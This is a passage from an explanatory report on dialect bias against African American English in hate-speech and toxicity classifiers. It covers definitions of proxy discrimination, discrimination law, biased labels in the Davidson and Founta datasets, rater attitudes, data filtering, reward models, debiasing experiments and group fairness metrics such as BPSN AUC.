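Testing each region separately also catches rare signals that averages miss. For example, a slang word might appear in 1% of group A's posts and 0.01% of group B's, with group A writing 92% of the posts that contain it. That share is enough to flag the word even at B = 19, but the word's association with the group is only 0.006 on Datta and colleagues' measure, because most members of A never use it. In a standard census dataset, Sharma found that 92.5% of the 106 people born in Jamaica were Black, but a common measure of average association gave the feature only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

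The test is poorly suited to text. An expression that is twice as common in A's posts gives evidence of 2, which passes even at B = 3, but seven independent expressions like it combine to give 128. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal the group together. With tens of thousands of words to test, some will also look revealing by chance, so Sharma recommends confidence bounds and caution about multiple comparisons.

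Testing for a proxy is also harder when nobody has recorded the authors' groups, because the groups must then be estimated. Sharma's correction for estimated groups fails if the estimator uses the feature being tested. Sap and colleagues estimated groups from the words in tweets, and a moderation team would want to test those same words.

Sharma proposes extending the idea to language models by training a classifier to predict the group from the whole input. The system would then adjust any input that reveals too much about the group, perhaps by rewriting it in a "standard" dialect. Sharma notes that researchers haven't extensively tested whether such rewriting stays faithful to the original. Rewriting carries an added risk in moderation because it could soften an insult or create one.

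Yeom and colleagues have a better method for signals spread over many words, though it covers only linear models. If a model's score is β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …, they treat any partial sum as a possible proxy, where each term can keep all, part or none of its weight. A partial sum's association is its squared correlation with group membership, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score.

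Suppose 50 expressions each appear in 20% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's, independently within each group, and the model gives them equal weight. One expression has an association of 0.009 with group membership. The sum of all 50 has an association of 0.32, and its influence is more than 70 times that of a single expression. Datta and colleagues had noted that their implementation would miss many weak proxies acting together.

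### When the dependence is wrong

Measuring a dependence doesn't show whether it is objectionable. Suppose a news site bans swearing, and swearwords appear in 10% of A's posts and 5% of B's because A's dialect uses some of them casually. A model that applies the ban perfectly will remove A's posts at twice the rate of B's.

Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definitions, the site can treat the swearing as a proxy or as a "resolving variable", which group membership influences in a way the site accepts as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Once researchers adjusted for department, women had a slightly higher rate. The overall gap is not discriminatory if department choice is accepted as a resolving variable, but someone who thinks the university steered women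 towards those departments will not accept it as one.

Data on groups, features, labels and decisions can't resolve such a dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal models can produce identical data even though only one contains unresolved discrimination. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which returns to this framework, describes the labelling of variables as "deliberate judgment calls". The other formal definitions also leave the decision to people. Datta and colleagues assume a "normative judgment oracle", in practice human experts, that judges each proxy the algorithm finds. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one input as a business necessity.

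An exemption for swearing covers less than it may seem to. If a site bans the word "ass", removing "I saw his ass yesterday" applies the rule, so any objection must be to the rule itself. If the site bans only disrespect, the word is just evidence of disrespect, and poor evidence in this sentence. A swearing ban also wouldn't excuse the first model above, which treats equally heated posts differently when they differ only in the marker.

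Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whose account both Tschantz and Hellman discuss, look instead at why the proxy is useful. They say proxy discrimination occurs when a feature predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. In the earlier worked example, the raters misjudged A's posts equally often with and without the marker. The marker therefore counts as a proxy, because it would not improve the predictions of a model that already had the group as an input.

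However, real raters usually see only the text. If the dialect itself misleads them, the marker predicts their mistakes even among posts by members of A, and the definition no longer applies, although the harm to the people who wrote them is at least as direct. Hellman raises a similar objection about lending, where postcodes predict repayment partly through wealth and income and would still do so if the bank knew each borrower's race.

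Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct. Capacity, use, a gap in outcomes, and use that occurs because of the capacity are separate elements. The case for calling something proxy discrimination grows as more of these elements hold and as each becomes stronger, but Tschantz finds no firm cutoff. Detecting and eliminating proxy discrimination in general would require a definition that is either artificially narrow or forbids almost all classification.

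Hellman accepts that "proxy" has several legitimate descriptive uses but thinks the important question is normative. Calling a trait a proxy in this sense means holding that a decision based on it should face the same scrutiny as one based on the protected attribute. Whether it should depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes. A machine-learning model can discriminate by proxy if discrimination only requires race to be a cause of the decision, but it almost never does if discrimination requires someone to consciously take race as a reason.

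Hellman takes the causal view. She argues that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them, so a proxy must carry a similar social meaning. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Postcodes are a less clear case, but the well-known history of racial exclusion in lending makes it plausible that they count as a proxy for race. A university's preference for applicants whose parents didn't attend college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students.

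Dialect seems closer to the Wellesley example than to the example of a parent's education, since many readers associate AAE with Black speakers and its grammar has no other bearing on whether a post is abusive. On Hellman's account, an equally predictive signal with no such association, such as the hour of posting, would not count as a proxy. This is a weakness of the account if the concern is wrongful removals, because the same people would lose the same number of posts.

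### Direct and indirect discrimination

In European law, whether a defendant can justify discrimination depends largely on whether it is classified as direct or indirect. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic, and a defendant generally cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and it is lawful if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

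A decision based on a proxy can still be direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. Weerts and colleagues argue that courts in effect require a deterministic link rather than a statistical one. British judges look for an exact correspondence between the proxy and the characteristic. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination against men aged 60 to 64, because the rule disadvantaged only men. The proxy must also have significantly influenced the outcome, so it is not enough that a model could have used it.

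Dialect is hard to place under this test. Many Black Americans don't write AAE and some other people do, which points towards indirect discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a person's country of birth cannot by itself establish their ethnic origin. But it has also held that a workplace ban limited to large, conspicuous religious or political signs is liable to be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Courts have not settled whether a combination of many word choices would count as one inextricably linked proxy. Discrimination law also applies more broadly in some sectors than others, and most broadly in employment, so none of these cases automatically applies to the removal of a post.

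In American law, by contrast, disparate treatment, the counterpart of direct discrimination, requires an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men, finding that the legislature had not adopted it "because of" its effect on women. A dialect signal that a model learned from its labels would rarely meet that standard. A claimant can instead allege disparate impact, but the defendant can then plead business necessity. According to Tschantz, this defence has become so easy to establish that companies using machine-learned models can largely avoid liability.

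### Whether a moderator should know the speaker's group

Blindness, the principle behind Meta's race-blind rules, has an obvious appeal, which is that identical words receive identical treatment. The case against it is partly mathematical. Suppose a dialect adds an average of two casual swearwords to a long post. A fair score would subtract those two before judging the rest, and a model can do so only if it detects the dialect. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear version, the score is

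score = λ × (swearwords − β × dialect)

where β is the number of swearwords that the dialect itself adds and λ is the weight the model gives to the rest. They show that withholding the proxy is sufficient when it has no effect on the other inputs. Text can hardly meet this condition, since the dialect consists of the words. Estimating β is also difficult, because the group may influence swearing in ways unrelated to dialect, and a simple comparison of averages would mix the two effects.

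Reclaimed slurs make the case for awareness more intuitive. In the earlier example of 100 identical posts, knowing the speaker's group would perfectly separate the friendly greetings from the attacks. In real conversations, members of a group can also attack one another with the same word, so the speaker's group alone would not always distinguish the two. The preceding messages and the target's reply might supply much of the missing information without a record of anyone's race.

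Giving the model each user's group also has serious drawbacks. Two people could post the same sentence and get different outcomes because of their race, which is the plainest form of direct discrimination. Predictive accuracy is no defence in Europe, where the Court of Justice rejected the use of gender in setting insurance premiums even though it helps predict claims. Biased labels add to the problem. In the earlier worked example, the group predicted the raters' mistakes much better than the marker did, so a model trained on those labels with the group as an input would treat A's acceptable posts more harshly than a model without that input. Including the group helps only if the developers also have a better standard than the raters' judgements to correct towards.

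A platform could instead keep group information out of decisions and use it only for testing and development. Sharma does this by never giving the deployed model the protected attribute, but notes that the legality of this approach isn't settled. A platform may also be legally better off not knowing that its model relies on a proxy. Tschantz describes a disagreement in which Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole hesitate to condemn proxy discrimination that nobody has noticed, though they are uncomfortable with "placing a premium on ignorance". Westreich and Grimmelmann object that liability based on what a company knows about its model would discourage the company from examining it closely. A platform that neither records nor estimates its users' groups couldn't discover, for example, that it removes 17% of one group's posts and 6% of another's.

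## Evidence from training data and the people who label it

In the worked example, raters wrongly marked 20% of one group's acceptable posts and 2% of the other's. Researchers can rarely measure such rates in a real dataset, because they would need a second set of labels that they trusted more than the first. Instead, they have compared labels with dialect, given raters extra information, asked raters about their beliefs, and altered training data to see what a model learns. Much of this work uses the Davidson and Founta datasets.

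### Two collections of tweets

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tried to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They started with the website Hatebase's list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had used them. They collected those users' 85.4 million tweets and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a term from the list. Every tweet in the dataset therefore contains a listed term, although some terms, such as "bird" and "charlie", are usually harmless.

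Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site, sorted the tweets into hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They were given a definition of hate speech and told to consider how the words were used. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. Of the tweets, 5% were labeled hate speech, 76% offensive and about 17% neither.

Davidson and colleagues noted that some African Americans use one reclaimed slur in everyday conversation online, and that people quote rap lyrics containing slurs. They intended the middle category to keep such tweets out of the hate speech class, but it still labels them offensive. Researchers who later merged the two classes into a single "toxic" class lost the distinction.

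In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Founta, Djouvas and colleagues tried to avoid a pure keyword sample. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They then combined about 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 that software had rated as strongly negative and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms, one of them again Hatebase's. Only about 4% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful.

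The team started with seven labels and tested them on 300 tweets. Raters couldn't reliably tell "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" apart, so the team merged these into "abusive". It also dropped "cyberbullying", which raters seldom chose, and kept "hateful", "spam" and "normal". Five CrowdFlower workers then labeled each of the 80,000 tweets, and at least four agreed on 56% of the tweets. The version that most later studies use has about 100,000 tweets.

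The paper defines abusive language as strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language with profanity that demeans someone or something, or that can "show intense emotion". A rater who applies this definition could label a tweet abusive because its author swears with delight. That label isn't clearly the rater's mistake, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats it as a reason to remove the tweet.

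The Founta raters also came mostly from outside the communities whose tweets they judged. 48% reported Venezuelan nationality and 9.8% American, and more than half reported an income below €10,000 a year. The dataset doesn't measure how familiar each rater was with AAE. Someone can read English well and still have little experience of the dialect.

### How labels line up with dialect

Sap and colleagues applied their group estimator to both datasets and calculated how strongly the probability that a tweet is in AAE correlates with each label.

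| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with estimated AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.06 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.42 |
| Davidson | None | 4,163 | −0.41 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.14 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.35 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.10 |
| Founta | None | 53,851 | −0.31 |

In the Davidson dataset, African American English (AAE) has a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and almost no correlation with "hate speech". A correlation of 0.42 is substantial for a single feature of a text, but it explains only about 18% of the variation in the labels. It would carry over fully to a platform that removed everything offensive, but very little to one that removed only hate speech.

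Biased raters are one possible cause of the correlation between African American English (AAE) and toxic labels. Another is that the dialect estimator and the raters respond to the same words. Sap and colleagues give "ass" as an example of a word that both marks AAE and is associated with toxic labels. A rater who objects to that word in any dialect would contribute to the correlation without noticing the dialect.

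The keyword search could also contribute to the correlation, if AAE tweets mostly entered the Davidson dataset through a reclaimed slur and white-aligned tweets more often entered through words like "bird". This explanation is weaker for the Founta dataset, where the correlation is nearly as large even though most of the original tweets were a random sample.

Xia and colleagues later counted the labels. Raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as hateful or offensive, and 71% of those in the Founta test set. The figures for all tweets in the two datasets are about 83% and 32%, so the gap between AAE tweets and tweets overall is wider in the Founta dataset, even though a smaller share of its AAE tweets has a toxic label.

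Because 97% of the AAE tweets are labeled toxic, a model has very few examples of acceptable AAE to learn from. The dataset is also a poor test because only 49 AAE tweets in the test set are labeled non-toxic, so each one that a model wrongly flags raises the measured false positive rate for AAE by about two percentage points. Xia and colleagues suspect that this shortage is why adversarial training, which discourages a model from encoding dialect, did not improve results on the Davidson dataset.

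### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether raters would judge the same tweets differently if they knew more about them, which correlations can't show. They used 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, chosen to cover both dialects and the various labels. They recruited separate workers for each of three conditions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

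In the control condition, workers saw no information about dialect or race. In the dialect condition, they saw the tweet's estimated dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. In the race condition, they were told to consider the author's likely racial background, for example, that a tweet in AAE probably came from an African American user. Five workers per condition rated whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. Sap and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

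The results for AAE tweets were as follows.

| Condition | Offensive to anyone: yes / maybe / no | Mean, offensive to anyone | Mean, offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% / 25.1% / 32.3% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% / 22.7% / 44.1% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Likely race | 30.1% / 28.4% / 41.4% | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information lowered the mean rating for "offensive to anyone" by a fifth. For "offensive to the rater", only the drop in the race condition was statistically significant. Since all three sets of workers rated the same tweets, the wording can't explain the change. This is the best evidence that some toxic labels on AAE come from missing context.

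The wording of the question affected scores even more than the hint about dialect did. Without the hint, workers gave AAE tweets an offensiveness score of 0.55 when asked whether the tweets could offend anyone, and 0.33 when asked whether they themselves were offended. A developer who tells raters to mark whatever might offend somebody will collect many more toxic labels for AAE than one who asks for the rater's own reaction.

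The experiment has several weaknesses. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, so it gives little evidence of how AAE speakers would label the tweets. Sap and colleagues also warn that people want to avoid seeming prejudiced. A worker told that the author is probably Black may choose "no" for that reason, without understanding the tweet any better. The hint came from the estimator, which is sometimes wrong.

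A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Some AAE tweets in these datasets are real insults, and a prompt that makes raters more forgiving could lead them to excuse those too. To tell whether raters understood the tweets better or were just more lenient, researchers would need judgements from people who know the dialect, ideally after reading the conversation around each tweet.

Even in the control condition, workers often disagreed with the original labels. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the Davidson labels and at 0.33 with the Founta labels. Part of the disagreement arose because the workers answered different questions from the original raters, but a new set of raters would clearly not have reproduced the Founta dataset.

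### What raters believe

The two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examined whether differences among raters explain such disagreements. The participants, who all lived in the United States, rated how offensive and how racist posts were. They also answered questions designed to measure seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, traditionalism, support for unrestricted speech and the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

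In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, chosen so that each was vulgar, written in African American English (AAE) or anti-Black, but never more than one of these. One anti-Black post read "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", which contains no slur or swearword. The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work, with 571 posts and 173 raters. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. The AAE posts in this study came from the Founta dataset and could also be vulgar.

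In both studies, people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. In the first study, they also rated these posts as less racist. Conservatives and supporters of unrestricted speech also tended to see less racism in the posts. People who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ratings.

For AAE, the pattern was reversed and weaker. In the first study, conservatives and people with higher scores for racist beliefs rated AAE posts as somewhat more racist, but no attitude predicted how offensive people found them. In the second study, conservatives and traditionalists found AAE posts more offensive, while the association with racist beliefs was not quite statistically significant. The difference between the studies may be due to vulgarity, which only the second allowed in AAE posts. In the first study, conservatives and traditionalists rated swearing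 unrelated to race or dialect as more offensive than others did.

*Annotators with Attitudes* suggests that some raters label harmless AAE posts racist because they associate the dialect with Black identity and regard any reference to race as racist. Conservative raters in the second study gave particularly high racism ratings to AAE posts containing a reclaimed slur.

The raters' race did not affect their ratings of African American English (AAE) in either study, although the researchers expected it to. Developers can't assume that hiring more Black raters will remove the problem, since attitudes towards AAE vary among Black Americans. Raters who know the dialect may be a better choice than raters of a particular race, but neither study tested knowledge of AAE directly.

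The two tendencies together are worse for a classifier than either alone. If the same raters underrate the toxicity of attacks on Black people and overrate the toxicity of AAE, a model trained on their labels will learn to miss abuse aimed at Black users and to flag some of what those users write. Equal numbers of the two errors would not cancel out, because both could affect the same people.

*Annotators with Attitudes* also includes a small test of Perspective, which it describes as a pilot. On AAE posts, Perspective's scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings given by people who believed in one correct English than with those given by people who did not. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated somewhat more closely with the ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by the rest (0.17), but this difference was not quite statistically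 significant.

These are all associations, so they don't show that a belief caused a rating. The participants also gave their own opinions, whereas the Davidson and Founta raters had definitions to follow, which may have left less room for their attitudes to affect the labels. American political divisions are unlikely to explain the labels in the Founta dataset, given where most of its raters came from.

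### The text behind language models

Language models that moderate from a written policy learned about dialects mostly in pretraining, when they learned to predict text from a huge collection made up largely of web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 openly available collections. The share of documents that their estimator classed as African American English (AAE) ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in its successor, RedPajama-v2, which is filtered relatively little.

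Filtering explains part of the shortage of African American English (AAE) in training data. The makers of C4, another widely used collection, excluded pages containing terms from a block list. The counts that Deas and colleagues give for C4 with and without the list imply that this removed 37% of the documents classed as AAE but only about 8% of all documents. The filtering also changed which features of AAE remained. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running", were the most common AAE feature before filtering and far less common afterwards.

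Newer filters are models that score documents for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to discard the AAE documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

This result is uncertain because the estimator appears to misclassify many documents as AAE. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked C4 documents that the estimator had classed as AAE. They found identifiable AAE features in 45% of those with an estimated probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of musicians. The filter test used RedPajama-v2 documents with an estimated probability of at least 0.8. If that dataset resembles C4, most of these documents weren't AAE, and the filters may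 have been right to reject many of them. The documents classed as AAE were also shorter on average, which could affect their quality scores.

The C4 block list is less of a problem because we know that each page was removed for containing a banned term. But the 37% still includes documents that the estimator misclassified as AAE.

The AAE left in these collections often represents everyday speech poorly. About 12% of the documents classed as AAE in the filtered version of C4 shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. The AAE speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. A model that learns AAE mainly from lyrics and imitations could associate its grammar with swearing more strongly than the two are linked in real conversations.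 Deas and colleagues did not train models to test this, and they couldn't examine the training data of the leading commercial models.

### Reward models

After pretraining, developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. It therefore passes on the preferences of whoever made those choices. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models. It took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used fixed rules to convert the grammar and spelling to African American English.

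All 17 models became less accurate at picking the preferred answer, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the original answers higher than the AAE versions, and preferred a white-aligned answer even when the prompt was in AAE.

Results differed for pairs written by people. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, together with human translations into white-aligned English. Six of the reward models preferred the white-aligned versions, nine preferred the AAE originals, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also imperfect, because the human pairs had no prompts, which reward models normally expect. But the rules that produced the other AAE texts can make them sound unnatural. In earlier work, AAE speakers rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only about 3 out of 5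 on average. With those texts, the reward models may have been penalising strange English as much as AAE.

Scoring a chatbot's answers also differs from moderating a post. An AAE speaker might want a chatbot to reply in white-aligned English and still expect a moderator to understand AAE. The fall in accuracy is more relevant to moderation because it suggests that a change of dialect can make a model worse at judging content.

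Bias early in development doesn't always lead to stricter treatment later. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open language models refused fewer requests when the instructions contained features of African American English.

### Language models as labellers

When a language model labels the training data for a smaller classifier, its instructions play part of the role that a human rater's beliefs would. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* by asking two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, to label 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Each prompt told the model to answer either as a member of the group or as an outsider, such as a Catholic judging statements about Muslims.

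When the prompt described the role in one line, models labelling as members of the group matched the human labels more closely overall than models labelling as outsiders. They generally missed fewer hateful statements but wrongly flagged more acceptable ones. A developer could therefore change the balance of mistakes in a training set by changing a few words of the prompt.

This experiment varied the group that a statement was about, so it provides no evidence about the effect of an author's dialect. A model's answers "as a Muslim" are also not evidence of what Muslims think. Gajewska and colleagues mention earlier work by Fröhling and others that is closer to Sap and colleagues' experiment. In Fröhling's work, a language model was more likely to consider that a slur might be reclaimed when the prompt told it to label as a Black person.

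### Changing the data

If skewed labels teach a model to penalise AAE, changing the training data should reduce the penalty. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of changing the data. They used the Founta dataset without its spam, which left 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets, and trained the same type of language model, RoBERTa, each time.

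Filtering removes examples that a model could get right by relying on a shortcut. One version, AFLite, trains a group of very simple classifiers on different parts of the data, discards the tweets that most of them classify correctly, and repeats until a third of the data remains. Another, DataMaps, records how confident RoBERTa is in each tweet's label during training, then sorts the tweets into easy (confidence is high), hard (it stays low), and ambiguous (it fluctuates). Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model on a third of the data from each category.

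Bias-aware training keeps all the data but trains two models together. One takes only the estimated dialect of each tweet as input, while the other takes the text. Suppose the odds of a toxic label for some kind of tweet in African American English are 9 to 1, and dialect alone predicts odds of 3 to 1. In a simplified version where the two models' odds multiply, the text model needs to contribute only a factor of 3. Training therefore pushes it less toward using dialect as a cue. After training, the developer discards the dialect model and uses the text model.

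Zhou and colleagues relabelled some of the training data. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four examples of African American English (AAE) phrases with white-aligned equivalents and had it translate AAE tweets from the data. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation non-toxic, they changed the label to non-toxic. They changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%.

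The researchers tested each model on tweets in African American English that the original raters had labelled non-toxic, and on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The survey participants' tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison between Black and white authors assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

| Training | Correlation between AAE and toxic labels in the data | False positive rate for AAE | Flagged, Black / white authors | Gap in points |
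|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.41 | 16.8% | 12.6% / 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Bias-aware training | 0.41 | 16.1% | 12.6% / 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 13.2% / 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 11.6% / 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 0.30 | 16.0% | 12.2% / 6.8% | 5.4 |
| Hard third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 11.7% / 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 0.53 | 19.5% | 16.3% / 8.5% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 0.35 | 12.7% | 10.6% / 6.9% | 3.7 |

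Bias-aware training barely changed the results. Training on the hardest third of the examples lowered the false positive rate for African American English by about three points, but left the gap between Black and white authors almost as large as before. Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap.

It did so even though AAE remained more strongly correlated with toxic labels than in the hard third. The strength of the correlation is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave. Some of the correlation reflects tweets that really are abusive, and discarding tweets can weaken it but leave many of the wrong labels in place. Relabelling corrects some of those labels, so training no longer rewards the model for reproducing the mistake. Bias-aware training adjusts for the estimated dialect of a whole tweet, but the text model can still learn that particular AAE expressions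 predict a toxic label.

The model trained on relabelled data scored slightly lower on the test set overall. Its F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly flagged toxic tweets, was 91.6 instead of 92.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that this may not be a real loss, because the test labels also contain the raters' mistakes.

The accuracy of the new labels is less certain. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. If that rate held for all 954, they would consider about 150 wrong, though the small sample makes this estimate imprecise. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future projects recruit AAE speakers or experts and use translations written by people.

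The method also assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label. Whether they do depends on how GPT-3 handled the offensive words. It translated "fuck with this" as "like this", which is what the phrase means in AAE, and the tweet's label changed. In another tweet, it kept the swearing in "oh fucking hell take a day off man", and the label stayed toxic. In a third, it replaced a slur with "guy" in a remark that someone "needs anger management". That is a fair translation if the author used the slur in the reclaimed sense, but GPT-3 had no information about the author, and a better translator would have none either.

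The classifiers that judged the translations were themselves trained on the Founta raters' labels, which adds another source of error. The method only changed AAE labels from toxic to non-toxic, so it would probably have reduced the flagging of AAE somewhat even if many of the changes had been wrong. Training a model with 954 randomly chosen AAE tweets relabelled in the same way would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right tweets. Zhou and colleagues present the relabelling as a demonstration that label quality matters and strongly advise against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in its training data.

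## Comparing error rates between groups of authors

Zhou and colleagues tested their relabelled model on tweets from Black and white authors and compared how often it flagged each group's tweets. Many researchers have used the same design, sorting posts by author group, scoring them with a trained classifier and comparing the results. They don't need access to the model's workings, but they do need to know which group each author belongs to and which flags were mistakes. Most of the weaknesses in this evidence come from one of those two requirements.

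### What to compare

Overall accuracy can hide a large gap in error rates between groups. Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on the Davidson dataset, and its labels matched the raters' on 94.3% of the AAE tweets in the test data and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets that the raters had not labelled offensive, it labelled 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive and only 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. Raters had given almost all the AAE tweets in this dataset a toxic label, so a model that labels nearly all of them offensive is seldom wrong about them overall.

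The false positive rate exposes the problem, but it changes with the threshold, and different sites choose different thresholds. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measures based on how a model ranks posts. These start from the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable post. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds of post perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calculating the AUC on different mixtures of posts shows where the ranking goes wrong.

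| Measure | Violations come from | Acceptable posts come from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The model confuses the two kinds of post within the group |
| BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") | Everyone else | The group | The group's acceptable posts outscore other people's violations, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") | The group | Everyone else | The group's violations score below other people's acceptable posts, so the model is likely to miss them |

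Suppose a model scores two acceptable posts by group A at 0.3 and 0.7, and two violations by A at 0.8 and 0.9. It scores two acceptable posts by group B at 0.1 and 0.2, and two violations by B at 0.5 and 0.6. The Subgroup AUC is 1 for both groups, because the model ranks each group's posts perfectly. But A's acceptable post at 0.7 scores higher than both of B's violations, so the BPSN AUC for A is only 0.5. Any threshold low enough to catch both of B's violations also flags that acceptable post.

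Borkan and colleagues add a measure for shifts too small to upset the ranking, the average equality gap:

gap = ½ − P(a post from everyone else scores higher than a post from the group)

They calculate it separately for acceptable posts and for violations. It is 0 if neither the group's posts nor everyone else's tend to score higher, and 0.5 if all of the group's posts score higher than all of the others, as A's acceptable posts do in the example.

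Borkan and colleagues grouped comments by the identities they mention, not by who wrote them. On short test sentences containing the word "gay", an early version of Perspective had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.57. It could distinguish harmless sentences about gay people from toxic ones, but 43% of the time it scored a harmless one as more toxic than a toxic sentence about someone else. A later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.84. The same formulas work when comments are grouped by author.

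Neither these measures nor the false positive rate depends directly on how many of each group's posts are violations, which matters because that share can differ widely. In Borkan and colleagues' collection of 1.8 million comments, raters marked 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. However, all the measures depend on the labels being right, which Borkan and colleagues state as an assumption.

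### Gaps in models trained on labelled tweets

The 46.3% figure is the best-known result of this kind, but it is less precise than it looks. It is probably based on few tweets, since Xia and colleagues found only 49 non-toxic AAE tweets in their own test portion of the Davidson dataset. With about that many, chance could move the rate by 14 points either way. The rate also seems to count tweets labelled hate speech as "not offensive", so some of the errors may be hateful tweets that the model classified as merely offensive. Neither problem is likely to explain the 37-point gap between the groups. A model that Sap and colleagues trained on the larger Founta dataset had a smaller gap of 21.5 points, but the ratio between the two groups' rates was similar.

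Sap and colleagues then scored two collections of tweets without toxicity labels. One contained 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect. The other contained 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their own race, including 3,184 white and 374 African American people. For both, they compared the average probability that each model gave to its main toxic category.

| What they compared | Training data | AAE tweets or Black authors | White-aligned tweets or white authors | Ratio |
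|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, by estimated dialect | Davidson | 46.3% | 9.0% | 5.1 |
| False positive rate, by estimated dialect | Founta | 26.0% | 4.5% | 5.8 |
| Average probability, by estimated dialect | Davidson | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 |
| Average probability, by estimated dialect | Founta | 24.6% | 11.4% | 2.2 |
| Average probability, by stated race | Davidson | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
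| Average probability, by stated race | Founta | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.5 |

The ratio falls from about 5 to 2 partly because the average probabilities cover all tweets, including those that deserve a high score. It falls again to 1.5 when the groups are defined by race, which would be expected if the models react to dialect and many Black authors use AAE only sometimes. The ratio of 1.5 is the most relevant to whether such a model would treat Black people more harshly, and it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's group.

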